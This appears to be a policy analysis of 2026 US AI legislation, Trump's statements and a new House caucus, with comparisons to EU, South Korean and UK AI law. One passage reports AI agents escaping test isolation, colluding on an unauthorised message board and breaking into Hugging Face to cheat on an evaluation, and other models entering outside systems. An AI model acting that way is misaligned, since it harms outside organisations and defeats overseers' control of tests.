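On 1 December the House voted 249–176 for a bill to speed up permits for energy projects, sending it to Trump. The bill would make data centre developers pay for the power lines and other grid upgrades they need, at a cost of up to $6 billion a year, according to Mint's *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk*. They would also have to report their energy use. In return, developers of many kinds would get faster environmental reviews, and opponents would have 150 days to sue instead of six years.

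The White House supported the bill, and it won more House votes than there are Republican members, so some Democrats must have voted for it. Progressive Democrats and environmental groups opposed it because they thought it gave too much to fossil fuel and data centre projects. The bill makes it harder for governors to use the Clean Water Act to block pipelines, but it gives states the job of reviewing endangered species.

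### What the measures have in common

The table compares these measures with the FRONTIER Act, which had stalled in committee.

| Measure | Harm named | Main tool | Who bears the cost | State powers | Furthest step by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Sexual images published without consent | Criminal penalties and removal within 48 hours | People who publish the images; platforms | No override | In force |
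| CHATBOT Act | Obscene content, addictive design and help with suicide | Parental controls and protective defaults | Chatbot companies | No override in the committee's summary | Approved in committee in August |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Weak standards, research and skills | Funding and duties for agencies | Mostly taxpayers | No override in the sponsors' description | Sent to House committees |
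| Chip bills | Chinese military and AI development | Export bans and chip tracking | Nvidia, ASML and other suppliers | Not affected | Agreed for the final defence bill |
| Permitting bill | Slow approvals and high grid costs | Faster reviews, with developers paying for upgrades | Data centre developers; opponents of projects | Reduced in some areas, increased in others | Passed by both chambers |
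| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Catastrophic risk | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Frontier developers | Overrides state rules on the same duties | In committee, with one author rewriting it |

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the six whose central bargain takes away states' power to regulate AI developers. That is probably part of its trouble, because so much of the lobbying concerned preemption. But the permitting bill also limits what states can do, which shows that such a bill can still pass if its supporters get enough in return.

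Industry opposition also does not distinguish the measures that succeeded from the one that failed. Technology companies backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but Nvidia fought chip limits for two years, and a software trade group urged senators to reject the GUARD Act. Nvidia's resistance weakened as the limits became more likely. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia announced on the Monday before its chief executive testified to the Senate in December that it would require some overseas customers to use its own tracking software.

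Support from party leaders may matter more than the wording of a bill. The TAKE IT DOWN Act failed without a House vote, then passed the next year with the president's support. Negotiators removed one chip measure in 2025 and accepted three in 2026, after the House leaders of both parties had backed new limits. Comparing attempts on the same subject is more informative than comparing a deepfake law with a chip ban, although other things besides the leaders' support also changed between attempts.

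Six cases are too few to show which features of a bill matter, because five yes-or-no features, such as whether it has visible victims or a deadline, can combine in 32 ways. The FRONTIER Act was also less than five months old, and several of the other measures had taken longer than that to make progress.

### Do alarming events bring the parties together?

Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, argues that members of Congress now cooperate most often in response to crises. The examples are laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety from 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. But these are all laws that passed, and a proper test would also count the crises after which Congress did nothing.

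In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent left its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. A later review by Redwood Research and METR, two groups that study AI risk, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that OpenAI did not notice for roughly a week. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests.

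Members of both parties responded, mostly with letters. On 15 September seven Democrats and three Republicans asked House leaders to pass AI safeguards before a real catastrophe occurred. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a Senate vote on their bill to create a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. Later that month the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, urged Trump to work with China on AI testing and incident reporting.

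None of this led to a vote. Speaker Mike Johnson warned against stifling innovation, and the House left early for a recess that lasted until after the election. At least four of the ten who signed the September letter (Lieu, Obernolte, Trahan and Valerie Foushee) had already put forward AI legislation before July, so the letter is weak evidence that the incidents persuaded anyone new, though they did strengthen the argument of those four.

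The timing also suggests that the incidents were not the only cause. Several of the new efforts began about two months after the Hugging Face breach, but within a week of public warnings by current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slower development. Legislators may have reacted more to the fears of people inside the industry than to the breach.

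By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the three chip bills to the defence bill.

Both alarms strengthened existing demands for legislation. But the chip bills could be added to a defence bill and had the support of both parties' House leaders, while the Speaker didn't want a vote on the safety bills and few days were left on the calendar. An alarming event may therefore help most when a bill is already nearly agreed. The election could instead explain the chip deal, since it fell within those five weeks and many Republicans had just lost their seats.

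### Trump's changing statements

On 14 September Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax". He argued that the government already had enough power over AI companies and that restrictions could help China. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

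Trump's tone changed more than his policy. The order he signed in June already invited companies to let the government examine new models and rejected burdensome rules. Accepting guardrails while opposing robust regulation is much the same position, and it fits soft governance better than binding audits. The "hoax" post looks more like an exception than a starting point. Trump's November remarks give little reason to expect him to sign the FRONTIER Act, though a president who accepts guardrails in principle could more easily accept a bill than one who calls the danger invented.

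The incidents probably don't explain the change by themselves, because the Hugging Face breach had already been public for weeks when Trump wrote the "hoax" post. The election gave him another reason to sound more careful, since most voters disliked data centres and wanted more regulation. Industry leaders' requests for a slower pace also gave him a reason. All of this happened within about ten weeks, which is too short a time to separate the causes.

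### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Members of both parties founded the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. Its co-chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. They describe it as the first caucus in Congress to focus specifically on AI safety and security (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus*, 2026). The caucus plans to draft and endorse bills, connect members' offices with experts, and bring in developers and officials to brief Congress after serious incidents.

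Eight of the caucus's 29 founders are Republicans, counting Moran. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers the Republican presence notable because the White House has opposed AI regulation. Three of the eight come from Utah, which has only four House seats and whose frontier AI bill the White House opposed in February. However, joining a caucus commits a member to much less than voting for a rule does, and this one has "innovation" in its name, so membership may not indicate support for regulation.

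A caucus is an informal group and can't send a bill to the floor. The launch statement endorsed no bill and took no position on preemption. The caucus will find it difficult to do either, since its members include Trahan and Obernolte, who had not agreed on the new version of the FRONTIER Act. In early December the caucus was about two weeks old, so its incident response plan had not had a real test.

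### Do these measures avoid the hard questions?

A critic could say that Congress has agreed only on the easy parts of AI policy. Of the measures in the table, only the FRONTIER Act specifies what an American company must do before it releases a dangerous model, or who may stop it. On this view, the agreement resembles the "pseudo-consensus" that Jacobson and colleagues suspected in early state laws. The chip bills affect frontier AI by limiting the computing power available to Chinese developers, but they mainly restrict foreign rivals, which is easier for both parties than restricting companies at home.

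Supporters can reply that smaller laws build trust. Lieu and Obernolte presented their package as proof that serious policymaking was still possible "at a time of deep political division". Obernolte later wrote the Great American AI Act with another Democrat, which suggests that cooperation can carry over to harder subjects. But Cruz wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act with a Democrat, and within weeks of its signing he was the Senate's main advocate of a moratorium on state AI laws, a measure every Democrat voted to remove.

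The case that smaller measures build capacity is stronger. The 2026 defence act required the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and to finish a framework for doing so by June 2027 (Geltzer, 2025, *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity*). A January 2026 spending package set aside at least $55 million for AI measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and up to $10 million for CAISI (Tech Policy Press, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). People who learn to test models for these programmes could later help enforce a safety law.

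But $10 million is a tenth of what the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI each year, and as of June Congress had never formally authorised the office, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. To use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the Commerce Secretary would need experts who could recognise a dangerous model within days. Congress could fund those experts before it agrees on the power.

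## Comparison with the European Union, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Of the European Union, South Korea and the United Kingdom, only the EU fits the theory that conflict between two parties keeps Congress from passing a frontier AI law. The comparison is rough, but if the theory is right, a law should be easier to pass in the EU, whose legislature has many parties, and in the UK, where the governing party has a large majority, and harder in South Korea, whose legislature has two large and hostile parties. Yet South Korea's parties passed an AI law almost unanimously during a constitutional crisis, and Britain's government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by the end of 2025, although the opposition was far too small to defeat one.

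### The votes on the EU's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the 27 national governments. Members of the Parliament belong to political groups made up of national parties with similar views, and no group has a majority.

The Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023 and approved the final Act in March 2024. In June 2026 it approved a set of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The table shows how each group voted (for–against–abstained). The figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which draws on the official roll calls, and from the site's records of the 2024 and 2026 votes.

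| Political group | AI Act, June 2023 | AI Act, March 2024 | Omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 14–2–20 | 4–21–4 | 8–31–2 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 65–0–1 | 58–6–0 | 35–2–9 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 126–2–1 | 129–0–1 | 114–4–11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 85–1–7 | 80–2–7 | 57–0–11 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 131–6–11 | 153–1–4 | 167–0–1 |
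| European Conservatives and Reformists | 37–8–16 | 38–8–13 | 13–0–62 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right, until 2024) | 17–3–29 | 41–1–11 | |
| Patriots for Europe (far right, from 2024) | | | 20–6–51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right, from 2024) | | | 0–0–22 |
| Members without a group | 24–6–8 | 20–7–9 | 9–14–5 |
| Total | 499–28–93 | 523–46–49 | 423–57–174 |

The centre-right, centre-left and liberal groups supplied 362 votes for the final Act in 2024. That was more than half of the 618 members who voted, and enough to pass it without other support. Most Greens and most members of the two groups furthest to the right also voted for it.

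The AI Act received 523 votes in the European Parliament, or 74% of all 705 members. That share would have met even the US Senate's 60% standard for ending a filibuster, so the Parliament's lack of a filibuster does not alone explain why the Act passed. The Council also has a high threshold, since most laws need the support of at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

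Parties in a multi-party system still differ over AI, as the survey of Germans and Americans on biased chatbots showed, but the system may change what they gain by cooperating. The European Parliament has no permanent opposition, so a group that helps pass a law isn't giving a political win to a rival it hopes to replace at the next election.

### Live facial recognition

The hardest civil liberties dispute was over live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a police watch list. The Parliament's 2023 position included a full ban on AI for biometric surveillance. The centre-right had tried and failed to add exceptions for the police. National governments also wanted exceptions, and they had to agree to the final text.

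The final Act bans live facial recognition by police in public places except for three purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a genuine and foreseeable terrorist attack
- locating suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Each country also has to pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, so a government that opposes the technology can prevent its police from using it in public.

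Support shifted as this compromise would suggest. The share of voting Left members who opposed the Act rose from 6% in 2023 to 72% in 2024, while support in Identity and Democracy rose from 35% to 77%. Six Greens voted against the final text, compared with none in 2023. But the negotiators changed much else in the Act, including its rules for general-purpose models, and a roll call doesn't record why members voted as they did.

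The dispute over the AI Act split more clearly along left-right lines than the US House's tied 2024 vote on surveillance warrants. It also did less damage, because the Act could still pass easily if it lost nearly all of the Left's votes.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to delay and simplify parts of the Act. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen denied backing down and said companies needed technical standards before the strictest duties applied. Large American and European technology firms had lobbied for easier rules, and the US government had also raised concerns.

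The main delay affects high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the duties for stand-alone systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, so an AI feature that only assists users is not automatically high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody. Makers of AI for machinery have to comply only with machinery safety rules.

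Other changes made the Act stricter. The omnibus bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also gives the EU's AI Office more power to supervise systems that run on general-purpose models, including the power to inspect companies on site. Negotiators reversed some of the Commission's proposed cuts. For example, a company that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

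The EU did not delay its rules for frontier developers. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The EU therefore already has binding duties for frontier developers that Congress is still debating.

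The omnibus divided the Parliament more than the original Act did. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, reports complaints from both sides. The Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the Act and accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail", though they welcomed the ban on sexual fakes. The Conservatives and Reformists abstained because they wanted more simplification. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*, reports that one of their amendments would have exempted research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The Patriots tried to have the deal rejected and lost by 468 votes to 135.

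Most Greens voted for the omnibus and most of the Left voted against it, although both groups disliked the delay. Combining the unpopular delay with a popular ban may have won the Greens over. Renew was also dissatisfied because it wanted more simplification, but 84% of its voting members supported the compromise.

Support had been much wider in March 2026, when the Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The three groups furthest to the right had 193 members in June, of whom only 33 voted for the final text. If the groups were the same size in March, at least 44 of their members must have voted yes then, even if every other member did too. The true number was probably far higher, so much of the lost support likely came from the right.

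Nationality as well as ideology affected the vote. Only 7 of the 73 French members who voted supported the omnibus, while 57 abstained. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reports that French liberals and socialists largely abstained even though most of their groups voted yes. American party leaders face a similar problem when a senator has a home-state AI law to protect.

Of all 718 members, 59% voted for the omnibus. Under a rule requiring 60%, it would have fallen eight votes short, though some absent or abstaining members might have voted yes if their votes had been decisive. A supermajority rule can therefore protect an existing strict law as well as block a new one. But most abstentions came from groups that wanted looser rules, so sponsors might have weakened the Act further to win the eight extra votes.

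The Council adopted the omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, on 29 June 2026 (*Voting result*, 2026). Its new dates do not depend on whether the technical standards are ready. Legal 500 advises companies not to plan for another extension, though the EU could amend the Act again.

### South Korea: agreement during a crisis

South Korea provides the most direct evidence that two hostile parties can still pass an AI law. President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. The next day the opposition impeached the acting president over the ruling party's protests.

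South Korea's division of power resembled the one the United States will have in January 2027. The liberal opposition controlled the legislature, while a conservative administration could send bills back. South Korean legislators can also filibuster, and ending a filibuster takes three-fifths of the Assembly, or 180 votes if every seat is filled. The AI Basic Act received 260 votes, 80 more than that threshold.

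Both parties could claim credit for the law. It merged 19 bills, 5 from the ruling party, 12 from the opposition and 2 from both, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the committee responsible for technology approved the combined text unanimously in November, before the crisis began. The parties therefore only had to keep an existing agreement, which is easier than negotiating a new one a week after martial law.

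South Korean lawmakers postponed some arguments. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports disagreements over the law's scope and over copyright in training data. The technology ministry answered that the Assembly could pass further legislation later. In the US Senate, by contrast, Blackburn tried to settle copyright and preemption in the same draft bill.

Much of the Act promotes the industry. The government must draw up a plan for AI every three years and support research, data centres, start-ups and exports. The duties on companies are lighter and fall into three groups:

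- Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated content.
- Providers of high-impact AI, which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, must manage risks, protect users and keep a person in charge. The category covers uses in areas such as health care, hiring, loans and criminal investigation.
- Developers of models above a size threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the technology minister.

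South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is roughly a fiftieth of the maximum under California's SB 53. A company that neglects its safety duties is fined only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem.

South Korea's duties for very large models may not have applied to anyone at first. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that when enforcement was about to begin in January 2026, officials believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Legislators could therefore vote for frontier safety rules without burdening any company they could name.

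### South Korea's first year of enforcement

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with a grace period of at least a year, during which the government offers advice but does not investigate or penalise companies. Officials said they might extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions.

Companies have mostly asked what the law means. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that the government's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them about transparency duties. Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026) reports that only about ten companies had asked the ministry to rule whether their product was high-impact. The ministry is revising its guidelines and hopes to publish them in January 2027, when the grace period could also end, so companies may have little time to adjust.

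In November 2026 the lawyer Kang Ji-won argued that the Act leaves it unclear who has which duties, and that victims lack a good way to get compensation when an AI system acting by itself harms them (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). A strict law would have forced legislators to choose a side on questions like these.

The Assembly's later work has leaned towards promoting AI. It passed its first amendments in December 2025, and Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes measures to speed up the public sector's use of AI. From the start of the current Assembly in 2024 to 19 October 2026, members introduced 477 bills that mention AI. OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련* reports that 274 of them fell into four categories. Of these, 157 promoted AI or its use in other industries, 102 dealt with misuse and only 15 with safety and trust.

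South Korea therefore shows that two hostile parties can agree on an AI law, but leaves open whether they would agree on a costly one. Their agreement may also be what Jacobson and colleagues call a "pseudo-consensus". A better test will come when the government fines a company or proposes higher penalties, because the parties will then have to decide whose complaints to take seriously.

### The United Kingdom: a majority without a bill

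Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024. Its manifesto had promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in vaguer terms but did not announce an AI bill. The government had not introduced one by the end of 2025.

The opposition can't have been the main obstacle, because Labour could have passed a short bill on frontier AI without any other party's votes. The unelected House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year, but by convention it does not block laws that the governing party promised in its manifesto.

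A more likely explanation is that ministers came to see the bill as a risk to economic growth and relations with Washington. In January 2025 they adopted a plan to build more computing capacity and spread the use of AI. The next month Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Most of the companies a frontier AI law would bind are American, and Britain wanted a trade deal with the Trump administration.

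Copyright made it harder for the UK government to pass an AI bill quickly. In spring 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly amended an unrelated data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used for training. Ministers resisted, then began planning a broader AI bill that would also cover copyright. A broader bill would take longer to write and give both the technology and creative industries a reason to oppose it.

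Britain's AI Security Institute already tested leading models by voluntary agreement with the developers, so ministers could learn about dangerous capabilities without a law. The weakness is that developers can withdraw, but a government that wants access today may be reluctant to threaten the companies that provide it.

Britain's case is similar to those of Newsom and Lamont, who held back AI bills proposed by their own party because they worried about the effect on industry. But the British government usually decides which major bills Parliament considers, so a reluctant minister can stop a bill without a veto, leaving no vote for researchers to study.

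### Tools, liberties and the fear of falling behind

| | European Union | South Korea | United Kingdom (to the end of 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party system | Many groups, none with a majority | Two large parties, with divided government when the law passed | One party with a large majority |
| Duties on frontier developers | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | Binding above a size threshold, with small fines and a grace period | Voluntary testing |
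| Police use of live facial recognition | Banned with three exceptions | No ban in the AI Basic Act | No dedicated law |
| How fear of falling behind affected the rules | Helped to delay the high-risk duties | Tied safety rules to support for industry | Gave ministers a reason to wait |

The EU set the strictest limits on both companies and the police. South Korea's Act, unlike the EU's, prohibits no uses of AI, and it only asks companies to try to assess how high-impact systems affect basic rights. It does not cover national defence or security. In Britain the police used live facial recognition under general laws on policing and data protection. The Court of Appeal ruled against one force in 2020 because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, but it did not ban the technology.

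All three governments worried about losing ground to other countries, but that worry led them to different policies. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the country's AI law would provide a foundation for its ambition to become one of the top three AI powers, according to The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*. In September 2026 he said that Korea was in no position to slow down. Start-ups were less enthusiastic, and Lim Jung-wook of the Startup Alliance described "a bit of resentment" that Korea had to go first.

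In Europe, the same fear arose after the law was passed and led the EU to weaken it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and that the omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, reopening the Act has hurt Europe politically without making its companies much more competitive. Supporters of the Act could reply that a short delay is better than enforcing duties before anyone has agreed how to meet them.

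### Other differences between the three places

Comparing three cases can't isolate the effect of a party system, because too much else differs. For example, the cost of frontier rules falls largely on American companies, so legislators in Brussels, Seoul or London can vote for them more easily than a senator from California can. Europe's experience supports this explanation. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most capable models, and France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect.

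Dependence on American models can also discourage regulation. A government may fear that developers will release new models late in its country or not at all, or that the US government will retaliate on trade. The EU's market of 450 million people is hard for a company to abandon. Britain's market is smaller, which may explain some of its caution about regulating better than its party system does.

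American judges have used the First Amendment to block laws on deepfakes and laws that compel warnings, but the EU and South Korea require companies to label AI-generated content. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. American legislators have less reason to spend time on a labelling rule if they doubt it would survive in court.

Timing may matter as much as any of these factors. The EU and South Korea both passed their laws in 2024, before Trump returned to office and made opposition to AI regulation part of American foreign policy. Britain's new government had only six months to legislate before that change. If the EU had started in 2025, its three central groups might have written a weaker Act, or none.

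Neither South Korea nor Britain has anything like the fifty American states, so their legislators did not have to decide whether to override other governments' AI laws. The EU did, and its AI Act prevents member states from adding many rules of their own, much as federal preemption would in the United States. But the member states' governments negotiated the Act and voted on it in the Council, whereas American governors and state legislators have no vote in Congress on whether to give up their powers.
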